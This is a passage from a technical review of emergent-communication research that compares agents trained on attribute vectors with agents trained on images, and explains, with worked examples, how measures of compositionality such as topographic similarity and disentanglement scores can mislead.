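Perkins (2021), in *TEXREL*, gives a reason for preferring images to attribute vectors in these experiments. Spelled out, the argument runs:

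1. An attribute vector has one token for each factor, and the tokens combine by standing side by side. It is in effect a description in a compositional language.
2. A sender can turn this description into a compositional message by replacing each token with a symbol of its own.
3. A compositional code that emerges from attribute vectors may therefore reflect the form of the input, and not any tendency of the agents to analyse what they perceive.
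4. To find out whether agents have such a tendency, researchers should use inputs that are not already in compositional form, such as images.

The first two premises are hard to dispute. The colour–shape code translates the attribute vector symbol by symbol, while the colour–match code requires an extra computation.

But agents given attribute vectors often don't develop compositional codes, so copying doesn't seem to be what they do by default. Kottur's agents gave each object its own code when they had enough symbols. Elmoznino and colleagues trained agents on objects with symbolic attributes and found that ordinary training gave the lowest possible score, 1, meaning that the mapping between messages and objects was entirely arbitrary. The score rose only when they periodically reset the agents and taught the new ones from the previous generation's messages. So compositional input is not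 enough to produce a compositional code. This doesn't refute the third premise, because the resets may encourage copying, since a translated attribute vector is easy for a new agent to learn.

Compositional input is not necessary either. Choi and colleagues gave their agents only the pixels of images showing 40 kinds of object, with no attribute vector to copy. The only training signal was whether the listener correctly judged if it was seeing the same kind of object as the speaker. The agents developed a partly compositional code, with the shape at the start of the message and the colour at the end. A box was "aaaa" or "bbbbb", and red was "c" or "e".

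Even with images as input, the experimenters' factors still reached the agents in other ways. When Choi and colleagues paired objects at random, the agents named only the colour, which was enough for about 90% accuracy. The researchers then made sure that many pairs shared a colour and differed in shape, or the reverse. Kuciński and colleagues supplied the factors through the receiver's labels, and the code followed those labels even when they were nonsense. Perkins's argument therefore applies to more than the input. Replacing attribute vectors with images removes one source of structure that a code could copy, but the choice of distractors and the form of the receiver's answer can still convey the experimenters' factors. Examining an untrained sender's messages is a useful check, since any structure in them must come from the input and the network.

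### Generalisation, disentanglement and readability

Papers often use three other properties as stand-ins for compositionality. One is generalisation, which is whether the agents succeed with held-out combinations, such as a blue box when they have seen only other blue things and other boxes. *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks* (2024) recounts experiments in which all the compositional languages generalised well, but so did non-compositional ones.

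Disentanglement is a property of a representation and does not guarantee compositionality, which concerns how messages relate to meanings. Kottur's agents had perfectly disentangled input and still produced holistic messages. Messages could also be compositional without disentanglement, if a sender mixed colour and shape in its internal vector but separated them again when choosing symbols. Elmoznino and colleagues regard a perfectly disentangled representation as an extreme case of compositionality, in which each word fixes its own part of the representation regardless of context, a stricter condition than human languages meet.

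Human readability is a further, separate property, as Perkins showed in a second paper, *Neural networks can understand compositional functions that humans do not* (2021). Perkins built artificial codes by joining a word for each attribute and then disguising the result. In one disguise, cumulative rotation, each symbol is treated as a number and added to the disguised symbol before it, wrapping around to zero when the total reaches the vocabulary size. With "a" as 0 and "b" as 1, this turns the colour–shape code into the colour–match code.

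People who had learned some of the rotated messages got only 2% of the unseen colour–shape combinations right, even though the underlying words were familiar abbreviations such as "red" and "cir". A one-layer LSTM sender, trained on objects with five attributes, took about seven times as long to learn a rotated code as a plain one, and more than 20 times as long to learn arbitrary names. Another code, which mixed all the symbols of a message through a fixed matrix, only roughly doubled the LSTM's learning time, but people scored just 4% on it. The rotated and mixed codes both also scored as non-compositional on the standard measures.

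The networks in this experiment received attribute vectors, so rotation made a code harder relative to an input that already separated the attributes. For a sender that looks at images, how hard each code is would depend on which factors are easy to read from its vision network's output.

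## How compositionality is measured, and what goes wrong with images

A measure of compositionality compares a set of messages with a description of the objects they refer to, usually the experimenter's list of factors. For the world of red and blue boxes and spheres, one can calculate the standard scores by hand. The colour–match code is the most revealing case because "match" is not on the experimenter's list. Its second symbol separates the matching pair (the red box and the blue sphere) from the other two objects.

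### Topographic similarity

Brighton and Kirby proposed topographic similarity in 2006, and it has become the standard measure. It is high when objects with similar meanings get similar messages. For every pair of objects, the experimenter calculates a distance between the meanings and a distance between the messages, and then correlates the two lists:

$$\text{topsim} = \rho\big(d(x_i, x_j),\; d(m_i, m_j)\big).$$

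Here $\rho$ is Spearman's correlation, which uses ranks instead of raw values. The distance between meanings is often the Hamming distance, the number of factors on which two objects differ. For messages, most researchers use the edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one message into the other. Lazaridou and colleagues compared their 573-property vectors by cosine similarity instead, and reversed the sign of the correlation.

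For the colour–match code, the edit distance is simply the number of positions that differ:

| Pair | Messages | Message distance | Distance in colour and shape | Distance in colour and match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red box, red sphere | aa, ab | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| red box, blue box | aa, bb | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| red box, blue sphere | aa, ba | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| red sphere, blue box | ab, bb | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| red sphere, blue sphere | ab, ba | 2 | 1 | 2 |
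| blue box, blue sphere | bb, ba | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Every distance column contains four 1s and two 2s, so its mean is 4/3 and the deviations from the mean are −1/3 and 2/3. When messages are compared with colour and shape, the product of the two deviations is 1/9 in the first and last rows and −2/9 in the other four, for a total of −2/3. The squared deviations in each column add up to 4/3, so the correlation is (−2/3) ÷ (4/3) = −0.5. Ranking the distances first gives the same result, because each column has only two distinct values. When messages are compared with colour and match, the two distance columns are identical and the score is 1.

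There are 24 unambiguous codes with two symbols and two positions. The eight that name colour and shape score 1 and the other 16 score −0.5, so a code drawn at random scores 0 on average. A regular code for the "wrong" factors scores −0.5, which is worse than that average. The arbitrary code, which never reuses a symbol, has no score because all six of its message distances are 2, and correlation with a constant is undefined.

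### Positions and symbols

Two codes can have the same topographic similarity even if they combine symbols in quite different ways. *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages* (Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2020) therefore introduced two more specific measures. Both use the mutual information $I(s;a)$, which is the number of bits a symbol $s$ provides about a factor $a$, and the entropy $H(s)$, which is the number of bits the symbol could carry.

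Positional disentanglement is high if each position in the message is informative about only one factor. For position $j$, let $a_1^j$ be the factor about which the symbol provides most information, and $a_2^j$ the runner-up. For messages of length $L$,

$$\text{posdis} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L} \frac{I(s_j; a_1^j) - I(s_j; a_2^j)}{H(s_j)}.$$

In the colour–match code, the first symbol provides 1 bit about colour and none about shape, so the first position scores (1 − 0)/1 = 1. When the second symbol is "a", the object is a red box or a blue sphere. Colour and shape are each as uncertain as before, so the second position scores (0 − 0)/1 = 0, the same as a position filled with random noise. The average is 0.5. If the same code is scored against colour and match instead of colour and shape, both positions score 1.

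Bag-of-symbols disentanglement ignores order and replaces the symbol in a position with $n_k$, the number of times that symbol $k$ occurs anywhere in the message. For a vocabulary of $V$ symbols,

$$\text{bosdis} = \frac{1}{V}\sum_{k=1}^{V} \frac{I(n_k; a_1^k) - I(n_k; a_2^k)}{H(n_k)}.$$

This measure assumes that each symbol means the same thing in every position. The colour–shape code breaks that assumption, because "a" means "red" in first position and "box" in second. The number of "a"s gives half a bit about colour and half a bit about shape, so the code scores 0. The colour–match code scores higher, even when measured against colour and shape. Boxes get two identical symbols ("aa" or "bb") and spheres two different ones, so the number of "a"s gives 1 bit about shape and half a bit about colour, out of a possible 1.5. The score is (1 − 0.5)/1.5, or 0.33. If the second position had its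 own symbols, "c" and "d", the colour–shape code would score 1 and the colour–match code 0.5.

Chaabouni and colleagues built miniature codes by hand to show how far the measures can diverge. One code uses two positions together to express the first factor and a third position to express the second factor. It scores 1 for positional disentanglement, 0.82 for topographic similarity and 0.42 for bag-of-symbols disentanglement. In another code, each value has its own symbol but the symbols' positions can vary, and the scores, in the same order, are 0.43, 0.75 and 1. Across the codes that their trained agents developed from attribute vectors, topographic similarity and positional disentanglement correlated at only 0.08. Topographic similarity and bag-of-symbols disentanglement also fell as the number of possible messages grew, which makes it risky to compare scores from experiments with different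 vocabularies or message lengths. None of the three measures reliably predicted which agents could describe new combinations of values.

### Matching symbols to concepts

Bogin, Geva and Berant proposed context independence in *Emergence of Communication in an Interactive World with Consistent Speakers* (2018). It is high if each concept, such as "red", has one symbol of its own. For each concept $c$ in a set $C$, let $v^c$ be the symbol that most strongly indicates $c$. Then

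$$\text{CI} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c} p(v^c \mid c)\; p(c \mid v^c).$$

They estimated the probabilities with a word-alignment model from machine translation. One of their codes, which scored 0.74, named 15 combinations of colour and number. It named twelve of them with a symbol for the colour followed by one for the number, and the other three with a single symbol. They also rebuilt the image game of Choi and colleagues with eight colours and five shapes. The original training method reached 97 to 98% accuracy but scored only 0.11 to 0.19 for context independence, even though the vision networks had already learned to classify colour and shape. Their own best method scored 0.40.

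Carmeli, Belinkov and Meir (2024), in *Concept-Best-Matching*, go a step further and produce a dictionary. They list the agents' symbols on one side and the experimenter's concepts on the other, and connect each symbol to each concept with a weight $q$, the number of times the symbol occurred in a message about that concept. An algorithm then finds the one-to-one matching $B$ with the largest total weight:

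$$\text{CBM} = \frac{1}{Q}\max_{B}\sum_{e \in B} q_e, \qquad Q = \sum_i \max(|m_i|, |l_i|),$$

where $|m_i|$ and $|l_i|$ are the numbers of different symbols in message $i$ and of concepts in its label. For the colour–match code with "c" and "d" in second position, "a" matches "red" twice and "b" matches "blue" twice. The symbol "c" occurs once with a box and once with a sphere, as does "d", so each can add only 1. The total is 6 out of 8, or 0.75.

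The table gives all five scores, measured against colour and shape. The colour–shape and colour–match codes use separate symbols for each position. The probabilities for context independence are proportions of messages.

| Measure | Colour–shape code | Colour–match code | Arbitrary code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topographic similarity | 1 | −0.5 | undefined |
| Positional disentanglement | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
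| Bag-of-symbols disentanglement | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Context independence | 1 | 0.63 | 0.5 |
| Concept best matching | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

The colour–match code scores 1 on every measure when it is compared against colour and match. The last column shows that a score of 0.5 can mean very little, because in such a small world even arbitrary names coincide with concepts half the time.

Carmeli and colleagues applied their measure to images of coloured shapes on a black background, with 17 concepts for shape, colour and position. When each message had to convey only one concept, agents trained with Gumbel-softmax were 84% accurate and scored 0.62 on the measure. The agents used 11 symbols, and the algorithm could match ten of them to concepts, which left seven concepts without a word. With phrases of up to four concepts, agents trained by two different methods scored 0.52 and 0.55. The agents with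 the higher score were also more accurate (83% against 78%), but their topographic similarity was lower (0.23 against 0.34).

The same paper reports adjusted mutual information, which compares whole messages with whole labels. If the two share $I$ bits of information, of which chance alone would account for $I_0$, and $H$ is the larger of their entropies, then

$$\text{AMI} = \frac{I - I_0}{H - I_0}.$$

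A holistic code that gives each label one arbitrary name could score 1 on this measure, so a high value shows that messages follow the labels, but not that the messages have meaningful parts. Researchers often report several measures together. *CTD* (Carmeli, Meir and Belinkov, 2026) uses all of these except topographic similarity.

### Distances between images

When meanings are attribute vectors, the distance between two of them can be found by counting the attributes on which they differ. For images, *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* (Vanderplaetse, Siebert and Dupont, 2026) describes two usual choices: the cosine distance between the features that the agents' encoder extracts, and the number of labelled attributes on which the images differ.

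Comparing the pixels directly would be simpler, but it can give a compositional language a low score. Suppose a sender describes the earlier two-by-four images, which show a bright or dim square in one of three positions, using one symbol for position and another for brightness. Its topographic similarity is 1 against those two labels but only 0.42 against the Euclidean distance between pixels (the square root of the summed squared differences). Moving a bright square one step changes the image by 18, while moving and dimming it changes the image by 15.6, so two images can be closer when they differ in both factors than when they differ in one. The background also affects the distance. Brightening its four black pixels from 0 to 5 changes the image by 10, more than dimming the square does (8).

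Learned features reduce this problem but don't remove it, because nobody knows how much weight a vision network gives to the background, the texture or the object. *PatchGame* (2021) compared the overlap between messages with a perceptual distance from a pretrained VGG network. Across ten photographs per category, the two measures agreed closely for toucans, crabs and filing cabinets, but hardly at all for some other categories. With only 45 pairs of photographs per category, some of that variation may be chance. Even where it isn't, low agreement could mean either that the messages lacked structure or that they tracked something to which VGG gives little weight. *Emergent Communication between Heterogeneous Visual Agents through Decentralized Learning* (2026) compares the messages with each agent's own visual representation, so the comparison is at least based on what that agent sees.

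Labels exclude the background, but using them assumes we already know which parts of the image matter. The −0.5 for the colour–match code is a small example of this problem. *Measuring non-trivial compositionality in emergent communication* contains a larger one, with 25 numbered colours and 25 numbered shapes. One symbol encodes the difference between the colour's number and the shape's number, and the other encodes their sum. Of seven measures, only Andreas's tree reconstruction error rated this code and the other unusual but regular codes as highly compositional. But when the researchers let a neural network learn how to combine the parts, even random codes fitted well. Akkerman and colleagues instead scored each language against several descriptions of the same scene.

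### Synonyms and free word order

Scores can also be low when the experimenter has chosen the right factors. Suppose a sender has one symbol for each colour and each shape but uses them in either order, as if it said "red box", "sphere red", "box blue" and "blue sphere". Every pair of these messages has an edit distance of 2, so topographic similarity is undefined. Positional disentanglement is 0. The arbitrary code gets the same results, although anyone who knew the four words could understand every message in this one. Only the measures that ignore order give this code a perfect score. Synonyms can lower the scores on those measures too. If the sender uses two symbols for "red" equally often, "red" contributes at most 0.5 to context independence.

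Conklin argues that such variation is typical of emergent languages and hides their compositionality from many existing measures. In 2023, Conklin and Smith proposed four measures of this variation: synonymy, homonymy (one symbol with several meanings), freedom of word order, and entanglement. *Shaping Shared Languages* (2025) explains how the entropy-based ones work. Synonymy, for example, is low if each attribute value has one character in one position, and high if the language spreads the value evenly over all characters. *A Compressive-Expressive Communication Framework for Compositional Representations* (2025) applied these measures to MPI3D and to rendered 3D scenes, and concluded that they detect too narrow a kind of regularity when there are far more possible messages than objects.

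They also overlook words that are longer than one symbol. Boldt and Mortensen (2025), in *Morpheme Induction for Emergent Language*, designed an algorithm to find such words. It calculates the mutual information between every string of symbols and every set of concepts, selects the strongest pair, deletes that pair wherever it occurs, and repeats the process on what is left. In a game with images of coloured shapes, "32" meant "circle" and "7 7" meant "not blue". Words averaged 1.5 to 1.9 symbols in three image games, and 2.1 to 3.1 in two games with attribute vectors.

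In the image game where the sender described a single picture, topographic similarity was only 0.04. Yet each word corresponded to 1.01 concepts on average, as expected of a compositional code. The language also had about 3 bits of synonymy, equivalent to eight equally common words for each meaning, which could explain much of the low score. Alternatively, some of the apparent synonyms may convey differences between pictures that the labels leave out. The algorithm cannot distinguish between these explanations, because it requires meanings already divided into concepts, and nobody knows the true words of an emergent language.

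### Extracting rules automatically

The ASRD algorithm of Vanderplaetse and colleagues produces a list of rules instead of a single score. It groups the images by the value of one attribute, such as the first shape, and collects the messages for each group. It then finds the positions where all the messages in a group have the same symbol, and treats positions that change together as one pattern. Finally, it discards positions that never change in any group. The experimenter can also supply derived attributes, such as whether both shapes are filled.

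The researchers tested the algorithm on populations of ten senders and ten receivers that saw images through a ResNet-18 network. One dataset contained generated pictures of two black-and-white shapes in one of four spatial relations, with 100 possible combinations. The agents were only 24 to 36% accurate, depending on how the researchers passed on the image features, and topographic similarity was 0.13 to 0.24. In the weakest version, seven of the ten positions in a message never changed. The other three conveyed some information about the shapes. For instance, if the shapes were both filled but different, all three positions contained symbol 10. The algorithm found no rule for the spatial relation. This is more useful than a score of 0.13 because it shows what the messages described and what they omitted. But the algorithm could detect "both filled" only because the researchers had thought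 to include it.

The other dataset consisted of photographs of people, animals and round objects, cropped from larger pictures. Accuracy was about 95% and topographic similarity was close to zero, but ASRD still found between 12 and 25 rules per sender. For one sender, each rule linked a long string of symbols to a single attribute value, such as skateboarding, which Vanderplaetse and colleagues interpret as a sign of a holistic code. Such a rule may be a coincidence if few photographs show skateboarding. Conversely, a single exception in a large group hides a real regularity, as would a synonym or a change of word order. For the generated pictures, the researchers reduced this problem by ignoring messages that made up less than 15% of those for a combination.

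### Redrawing the image from the message

In *EmCom-Diffusion*, Omoto and Taniguchi (2026) evaluate messages without labels by testing how well an image generator can recreate the original picture from its message. They call this property visual reflection. It differs from semantic consistency, which is whether images with the same message resemble each other.

They first trained a sender and receiver on 118,287 photographs from the MS-COCO collection. The receiver had to pick the target out of 128 candidates, and each message had eight symbols from a vocabulary of 256. They then adapted Stable Diffusion, a pretrained generator that turns text into pictures, by training it on pairs of photographs and messages to learn a vector for each of the agents' symbols. Given a new message $m_i$, the adapted generator $G$ draws a picture, and a vision network measures its similarity $s$ to the original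 $x_i$. The score is the average over $N$ images:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s\big(G(m_i), x_i\big).$$

For 5,000 photographs that neither the agents nor the generator had seen in training, the results with three vision networks were:

| Input to the generator | DINOv2 | CLIP | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human captions | 0.438 | 0.726 | 0.730 |
| Agents' messages | 0.247 | 0.638 | 0.642 |
| Random symbols | 0.022 | 0.485 | 0.493 |
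| The same message for every image | 0.031 | 0.492 | 0.499 |

The messages clearly contain information about the pictures, and they allow distinctions that other measures miss. Omoto and Taniguchi chose pairs of photographs whose messages were equally far from a third photograph's message, although only one of the pair looked like the third. The generated image identified the similar photograph 78 to 80% of the time. Concept best matching identified it 69% of the time when the messages differed by one edit and 55% when they differed by three. Topographic similarity scored 50%, but only because the test made the message distances equal.

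Stable Diffusion draws plausible photographs whatever the input, so random symbols score 76% as high as real messages on the CLIP measure. On the DINOv2 measure they score only 9% as high. Because the agents also saw the photographs through DINOv2, this comparison favours the features DINOv2 encodes, even though DINOv2 looks like the better measure.

Even with the random baseline, a message could get credit for scenery it never described. If it conveyed only "giraffe", the generator would probably add grass and trees, because photographs of giraffes usually contain them. Omoto and Taniguchi acknowledge that the score depends on both the message and the generator, and that their baselines correct only for what the generator adds regardless of input. They did not include a baseline that supplied just the name of the main object, which would help to separate the two contributions. When they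 generated eight pictures from each message, the average distance between pictures from the same message was 0.26, compared with 0.33 between pictures from different messages. Much of each picture therefore came from the generator's random choices.

A high score would not show that a code is compositional either, because a generator with enough examples could learn arbitrary names for the four objects as well as it could learn the colour–shape code. Success on new photographs suggests that symbols keep some of their meaning from one message to the next, unless the same messages recur. But the score does not show what that meaning is, and Omoto and Taniguchi leave open whether the symbols preserve the identity of objects, their layout or their texture.

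## Direct comparisons of structured input with images

Researchers often say that compositional codes emerge less readily from images than from attribute vectors, usually citing the 2018 study by Lazaridou and colleagues, which has one half for each kind of input. In both halves, the agents played a discrimination game, learned by REINFORCE and had the same recurrent networks. The encoder had to differ, and for the attribute vectors it was a single layer. But the halves also differed in several other ways that make them hard to compare.

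### Everyday concepts as lists of properties

In the first half, the agents trained on 363 of the 463 everyday concepts and were tested on the other 100. The receiver chose among five candidates, so guessing would succeed 20% of the time. The sender could use up to 100 symbols, and the researchers varied the maximum message length.

| Maximum length | Different messages used | Accuracy in training | Topographic similarity |
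|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31 | 92.0% | 0.13 |
| 5 | 293 | 98.2% | 0.16 |
| 10 | 355 | 98.5% | 0.26 |

With two symbols, each message covered about 12 concepts, yet the agents still succeeded 92% of the time. A short calculation shows why. Suppose that each distractor fits the message with probability $q$, and that the receiver guesses among the candidates that fit. With $n$ candidates, its average accuracy is

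$$\frac{1-(1-q)^n}{nq}.$$

If 31 names divide the concepts into equal groups, $q$ is 1/31, and with five candidates the formula gives 94%. Any 31 names would do, whether or not they had meaningful parts. Lazaridou and colleagues suggest that the agents settled on ambiguous codes because better ones are hard to find and ambiguous ones already earn a high reward. (Brandizzi places this ambiguity in the pixel game, but the original paper discusses it for attribute vectors.)

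The longer messages had some structure. When the limit was ten symbols, 32% of the mammals had messages beginning "95 10", and 36% of the vehicles had messages beginning "68 95". Only 11% of the tools shared the most common opening for that category. These openings stand for categories rather than single properties such as "has a tail". Since mammals share many properties, a code that gave similar messages to all mammals would have positive topographic similarity even if it had no word for any property.

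The researchers then tested the trained agents on three kinds of unfamiliar object: the 100 concepts they had kept back, and two kinds of "chimera" made by drawing properties at random. In the first kind of chimera, each property kept its usual frequency, which might produce a mouse-like animal with wheels. In the second, all properties were equally likely, which might produce something square, red, furry and metallic.

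| Maximum length | New concepts | Chimeras, usual frequencies | Chimeras, equal frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 74.2% | 39.3% | 31.2% |
| 5 | 76.8% | 40.5% | 32.2% |
| 10 | 81.6% | 47.0% | 42.6% |

All these results are above 20%, but accuracy fell sharply when the properties no longer appeared in their usual combinations. It should have fallen much less if the code had a word for each property.

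With a limit of ten symbols, 98% of the messages for new concepts had never occurred in training, and the receiver usually interpreted them correctly. Lazaridou and colleagues count this as a sign of productivity, the ability to form new expressions from known parts. However, when the limit was two symbols, only 1% of the messages were new, and accuracy was still 74.2%. The sender mostly reused the message for a familiar concept, which was usually enough for the receiver to choose correctly. So success with new concepts doesn't require new combinations of symbols.

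### The sender that had learned nothing

Lazaridou and colleagues also examined messages from a sender with random weights. Its partner did no better than chance, but the sender still gave similar objects somewhat similar messages, probably because networks tend to turn similar inputs into similar outputs. For example, two mammals have overlapping lists of properties, so they put the sender's recurrent network into similar starting states, and it tends to produce some of the same symbols.

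The researchers infer that structured input may be enough to produce structured language. A more cautious reading is that we should subtract the untrained sender's score from a trained sender's before attributing the score to the game. The researchers plotted the effect but did not report the untrained sender's topographic similarity, so the size of this correction is unknown.

An untrained sender that receives images should also produce similar messages for similar inputs, but the similarity would be in pixels. Two scenes with the same floor colour would probably get more similar messages than two scenes with the same small object. Comparing attribute vectors with images therefore requires an untrained sender for each, and the 2018 paper reports one only for the vectors.

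### Four games with the same pictures

For the second half, the researchers rendered 100 images of each of the 40 combinations of colour and shape, varying the floor colour and the object's location. They set up four games. Sender and receiver saw the same picture of the target in games A and B, but in C and D the receiver saw the object in a different location. Game D also used only five colours, to match the five shapes.

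| Game | Candidates | Accuracy on test images | Different messages | Topographic similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 93.6% | 1,068 | 0.13 |
| B | 2 | 93.4% | 13 | 0.006 |
| C | 2 | 85.7% | 8 | 0.07 |
| D | 2 | 89.9% | 5 | 0.06 |

In game A, the start of a message indicated the object's horizontal position and the end its vertical position. The 13 messages in game B matched none of the factors in any obvious way. In game C, the messages mainly described colour, and in game D, each colour had exactly one message.

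The researchers also calculated how well a receiver would do if it knew certain factors perfectly and guessed among the matching candidates. To do this, they divided each coordinate of the object's position into three ranges.

| Game | Position only | Colour only | Shape only | Colour and shape | Position and shape | Position and colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 69.3% | 37.2% | 24.8% | 80.4% | 92.1% | 95.6% |
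| B | 97.2% | 93.2% | 90.1% | 98.8% | 99.3% | 99.4% |
| C | – | 93.2% | 90.1% | 98.8% | – | – |
| D | – | 89.6% | 89.2% | 98.5% | – | – |

These figures account for most of the changes of topic. With 20 candidates, several distractors usually share the target's colour, so a receiver told only the colour has to guess among them. The formula gives 37% for eight colours, as in the table. Position is the most useful single factor because two random objects are seldom in the same place. Rough position alone would give only 69%, but the agents reached 94%, so they may have described position more finely or added information about shape. If they used position alone, about 145 equally common positions, or a 12 by 12 grid, would be enough.

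With one distractor, the formula reduces to $1 - q/2$, and almost any way of distinguishing the pictures works well. Dividing them into seven or eight equal groups gives about 93% success, whatever the pictures in each group have in common. This fits game B, where 13 messages without a recognisable meaning were as successful as a perfect word for each colour would have been. In game C, position no longer helps, and colour helps slightly more than shape because there are eight colours and five shapes.

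Game D removes that advantage, and the agents still chose colour. The reward cannot explain this preference, so the cause is probably the vision network, which tends to pick up colour more easily than shape. Naming shape as well would have raised accuracy from about 90% to 98.5%, but the agents never did.

Linear probes on the sender's encoder gave these results:

| Factor | Guessing | Game A | Game B | Game C | Game D |
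|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 20% | 95.3% | 88.6% | 85.9% | 89.4% |
| Shape | 20% | 90.2% | 41.2% | 43.5% | 47.1% |
| Object colour | 12% | 24.7% | 63.8% | 65.8% | 82.0% |
| Floor colour | 33% | 36.4% | 45.4% | 43.8% | 42.3% |

Game A's encoder made shape easy to read and colour very hard, the reverse of the other three games, and the paper doesn't explain why. This difference makes it more plausible that the messages in game A conveyed position and shape, which would give 92.1%. It also shows that colour isn't always the feature a vision network learns first. Games A and B used the same images, so the number of candidates alone changed what the encoder represented.

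Lazaridou and colleagues concluded that codes learned from pixels "overfit to the particular game situation". The choice of distractors also affected agents given symbolic input. In one experiment, the researchers drew distractors that commonly appear alongside the target, so agents would often have to tell a goat from a sheep or a cow. Concepts that shared a message were then less similar, and with messages of up to five symbols, their median similarity fell from 0.43 to 0.17. Chaabouni and colleagues later chose a reconstruction game partly to avoid this dependence on distractors.

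### Did the pixels hamper compositionality?

The 2018 paper concludes that agents keep the structure of attribute vectors in their messages, but that with pixels their ability to form compositional codes is "hampered" by the difficulty of separating the factors. The topographic similarities seem to support this, at 0.13 to 0.26 for vectors and 0.006 to 0.13 for images. But games B, C and D are poor evidence because one word was enough for about 90% accuracy, and a code of five single-purpose messages has little room for compositionality. The score also compared messages with all four factors, including the floor colour, so even a perfect vocabulary for colour could not have scored 1.

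Game A is the fairest of the four to compare with the symbolic games, because it required detailed messages. Its score of 0.13 equals that of the symbolic agents with two-symbol messages, and their accuracy was similar as well (94% and 92%). The remaining gap is between 0.13 and the 0.26 of the ten-symbol agents, and many things besides pixels could account for it:

| | Attribute vectors | Pixel game A |
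|---|---|---|
| Objects | Everyday concepts, with properties that occur in bundles | Coloured shapes, with factors that vary independently |
| Training inputs | 363, one for each concept | 3,000, many for each kind of object |
| Candidates | 5 | 20 |
| Meanings used for scoring | 573 yes-or-no properties | Floor colour, object colour, shape and location |

The first row may matter most because the properties of everyday things tend to occur together, so a code that reflects only broad categories can raise the symbolic score. In the rendered scenes, an object's color does not predict its shape or position, so a code has to describe several factors to score well. The two scores therefore measure agreement with different kinds of meaning, and the difference between them cannot be attributed to the input. Choi and colleagues also showed, with similar images and another training procedure, that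 compositional codes can emerge from pixels.

### The same meanings as symbols and as pictures

Two smaller studies kept the meanings fixed and changed only the form in which they were presented. *The Emergence of Compositional Languages for Numeric Concepts Through Iterated Learning* (Guo, Ren and colleagues, 2019) had agents communicate about collections of up to five objects of type A and up to five of type B. The sender saw these 36 possible collections, including the empty one, in one of three forms. For example, two As and three Bs could be shown as a vector with one block for each number, a picture of five objects, or a "bag", an unordered list of five symbols. The receiver always chose among 15 candidates, and messages had up to two characters from an alphabet of ten.

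No pair of agents developed a compositional code from any of the three forms just by playing the game. The researchers then used iterated learning, in which each new pair first learns from the previous pair's messages and then plays the game. Topographic similarity rose over the generations for both the vectors and the pictures. The final code for the pictures was highly regular, though not perfectly compositional. No such structure appeared with the bags, which are symbolic.

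The results differed between bags and the other two inputs, vectors and pictures, rather than between symbols and pixels. Guo and colleagues tested an explanation by training new agents on ready-made languages. With vectors or pictures as input, receivers learned a compositional language faster than the other languages, but with bags they learned the irregular languages of ordinary agent pairs faster. A bag gives the number of As only implicitly, so the network has to count them. The main experiment had one run per condition, although the researchers say that earlier exploratory runs gave similar patterns. Each collection also had only one picture, so the vision network never had to recognise the same meaning in different pictures.

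In the second study, *On (Emergent) Systematic Generalisation and Compositionality in Visual Referential Games*, Denamganaï and Walker (2020) gave agents either small pictures of a heart or attribute vectors for the same pictures. In the main version, the heart's horizontal position, vertical position and orientation each had eight values, making 512 combinations. They marked half of each factor's values, either every other value or the first four, and held out every combination with at least two marked values. The choice of which values to mark greatly affected how well agents that saw pictures handled the held-out combinations, but had no significant effect for agents with attribute vectors.

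The way attribute vectors encode values probably explains this contrast. Each value has its own slot, and all slots are equally far apart. Renumbering the slots turns one split into the other, so the two tests are the same problem for a network with random starting weights. In pictures, neighbouring positions look alike, so the agents have seen a close match for each marked value in training when the marked values alternate, but often not when they are all at one end. Images are harder to take apart than attribute vectors, but they also show which values resemble each other, which the vectors don't.

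Denamganaï and Walker also found that training on small batches reliably raised topographic similarity when the input was attribute vectors, but had a less clear effect when it was pictures. They suspect the cause is batch normalisation, which rescales the vision network's activations using the other images in the batch. The symbolic encoder didn't use it. So even when the scenes match exactly, results may differ because of a detail of the encoder.

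### Two shapes on a grid

Akkerman and colleagues made a similar comparison with scenes containing two objects. Each scene was a grid of four cells with two different black shapes, such as an eagle and a rabbit, chosen from a set of 50. There are 1,225 pairs of shapes and 12 ways to place each pair, which makes 14,700 scenes.

The structured input was not an attribute vector but a graph, a set of nodes joined by edges. *Structural Inductive Biases in Emergent Communication* (2020) had already compared graphs with sequences and unordered lists as input. A graph keeps the features separate, as an attribute vector does, but it can grow to include any number of objects. The researchers tried four ways of encoding the positions:

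- as part of each shape's own node
- as separate nodes attached to the shapes
- as labels on the edges between the shapes, giving their relative position
- as a node for the relation itself, as in "above-left(eagle, rabbit)"

Agents given images did about as well as those given graphs. With 20 candidates to choose from, accuracy was often above 70%, compared with 5% for guessing. The two best inputs were images and graphs with labelled edges.

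To find out what the messages described, Akkerman and colleagues wrote several descriptions of every scene and calculated topographic similarity against each. The full description of one scene is "eagle top left rabbit bottom right". Removing words gives descriptions of only the shapes or only the positions, and a single word can replace the whole layout. The distance between two scenes is the number of words that differ, so it depends on the description:

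| Description | A butterfly replaces the eagle | The eagle moves to bottom left | The eagle moves to top right and the rabbit to bottom left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes and positions | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Shapes only | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Position of each shape | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Layout as one word | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A code that names shapes and ignores positions will agree best with the second row, and a code with one word per layout will agree best with the last. This method still relies on the experimenter's descriptions, but it can show which of them a language fits.

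Measured against the full description, the languages for images and for three of the four kinds of graph had similar, moderate scores. These languages fitted the positions better than the shapes, and fitted best when one word stood for the whole layout. The languages for graphs with labelled edges instead followed the shapes and scored near zero for positions. In that format only the shapes are in nodes, and the researchers tentatively suggest that the agents paid more attention to nodes than to edges. If so, how an experimenter designs the graph can matter more than whether the input is a graph or an image.

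Messages can convey shapes even when the score for shapes is low. Two shapes can occupy the four cells in six ways, ignoring which shape is where. If the distractors were random scenes, a receiver that knew only the layout would, by the formula above, be right 29% of the time among 20 candidates. The agents often exceeded 70%, so their messages must have conveyed a good deal about the shapes, though not in a way that gave similar messages to scenes with a shape in common. In the plotted training runs, the score for positions fell over time while the score for shapes rose slightly.

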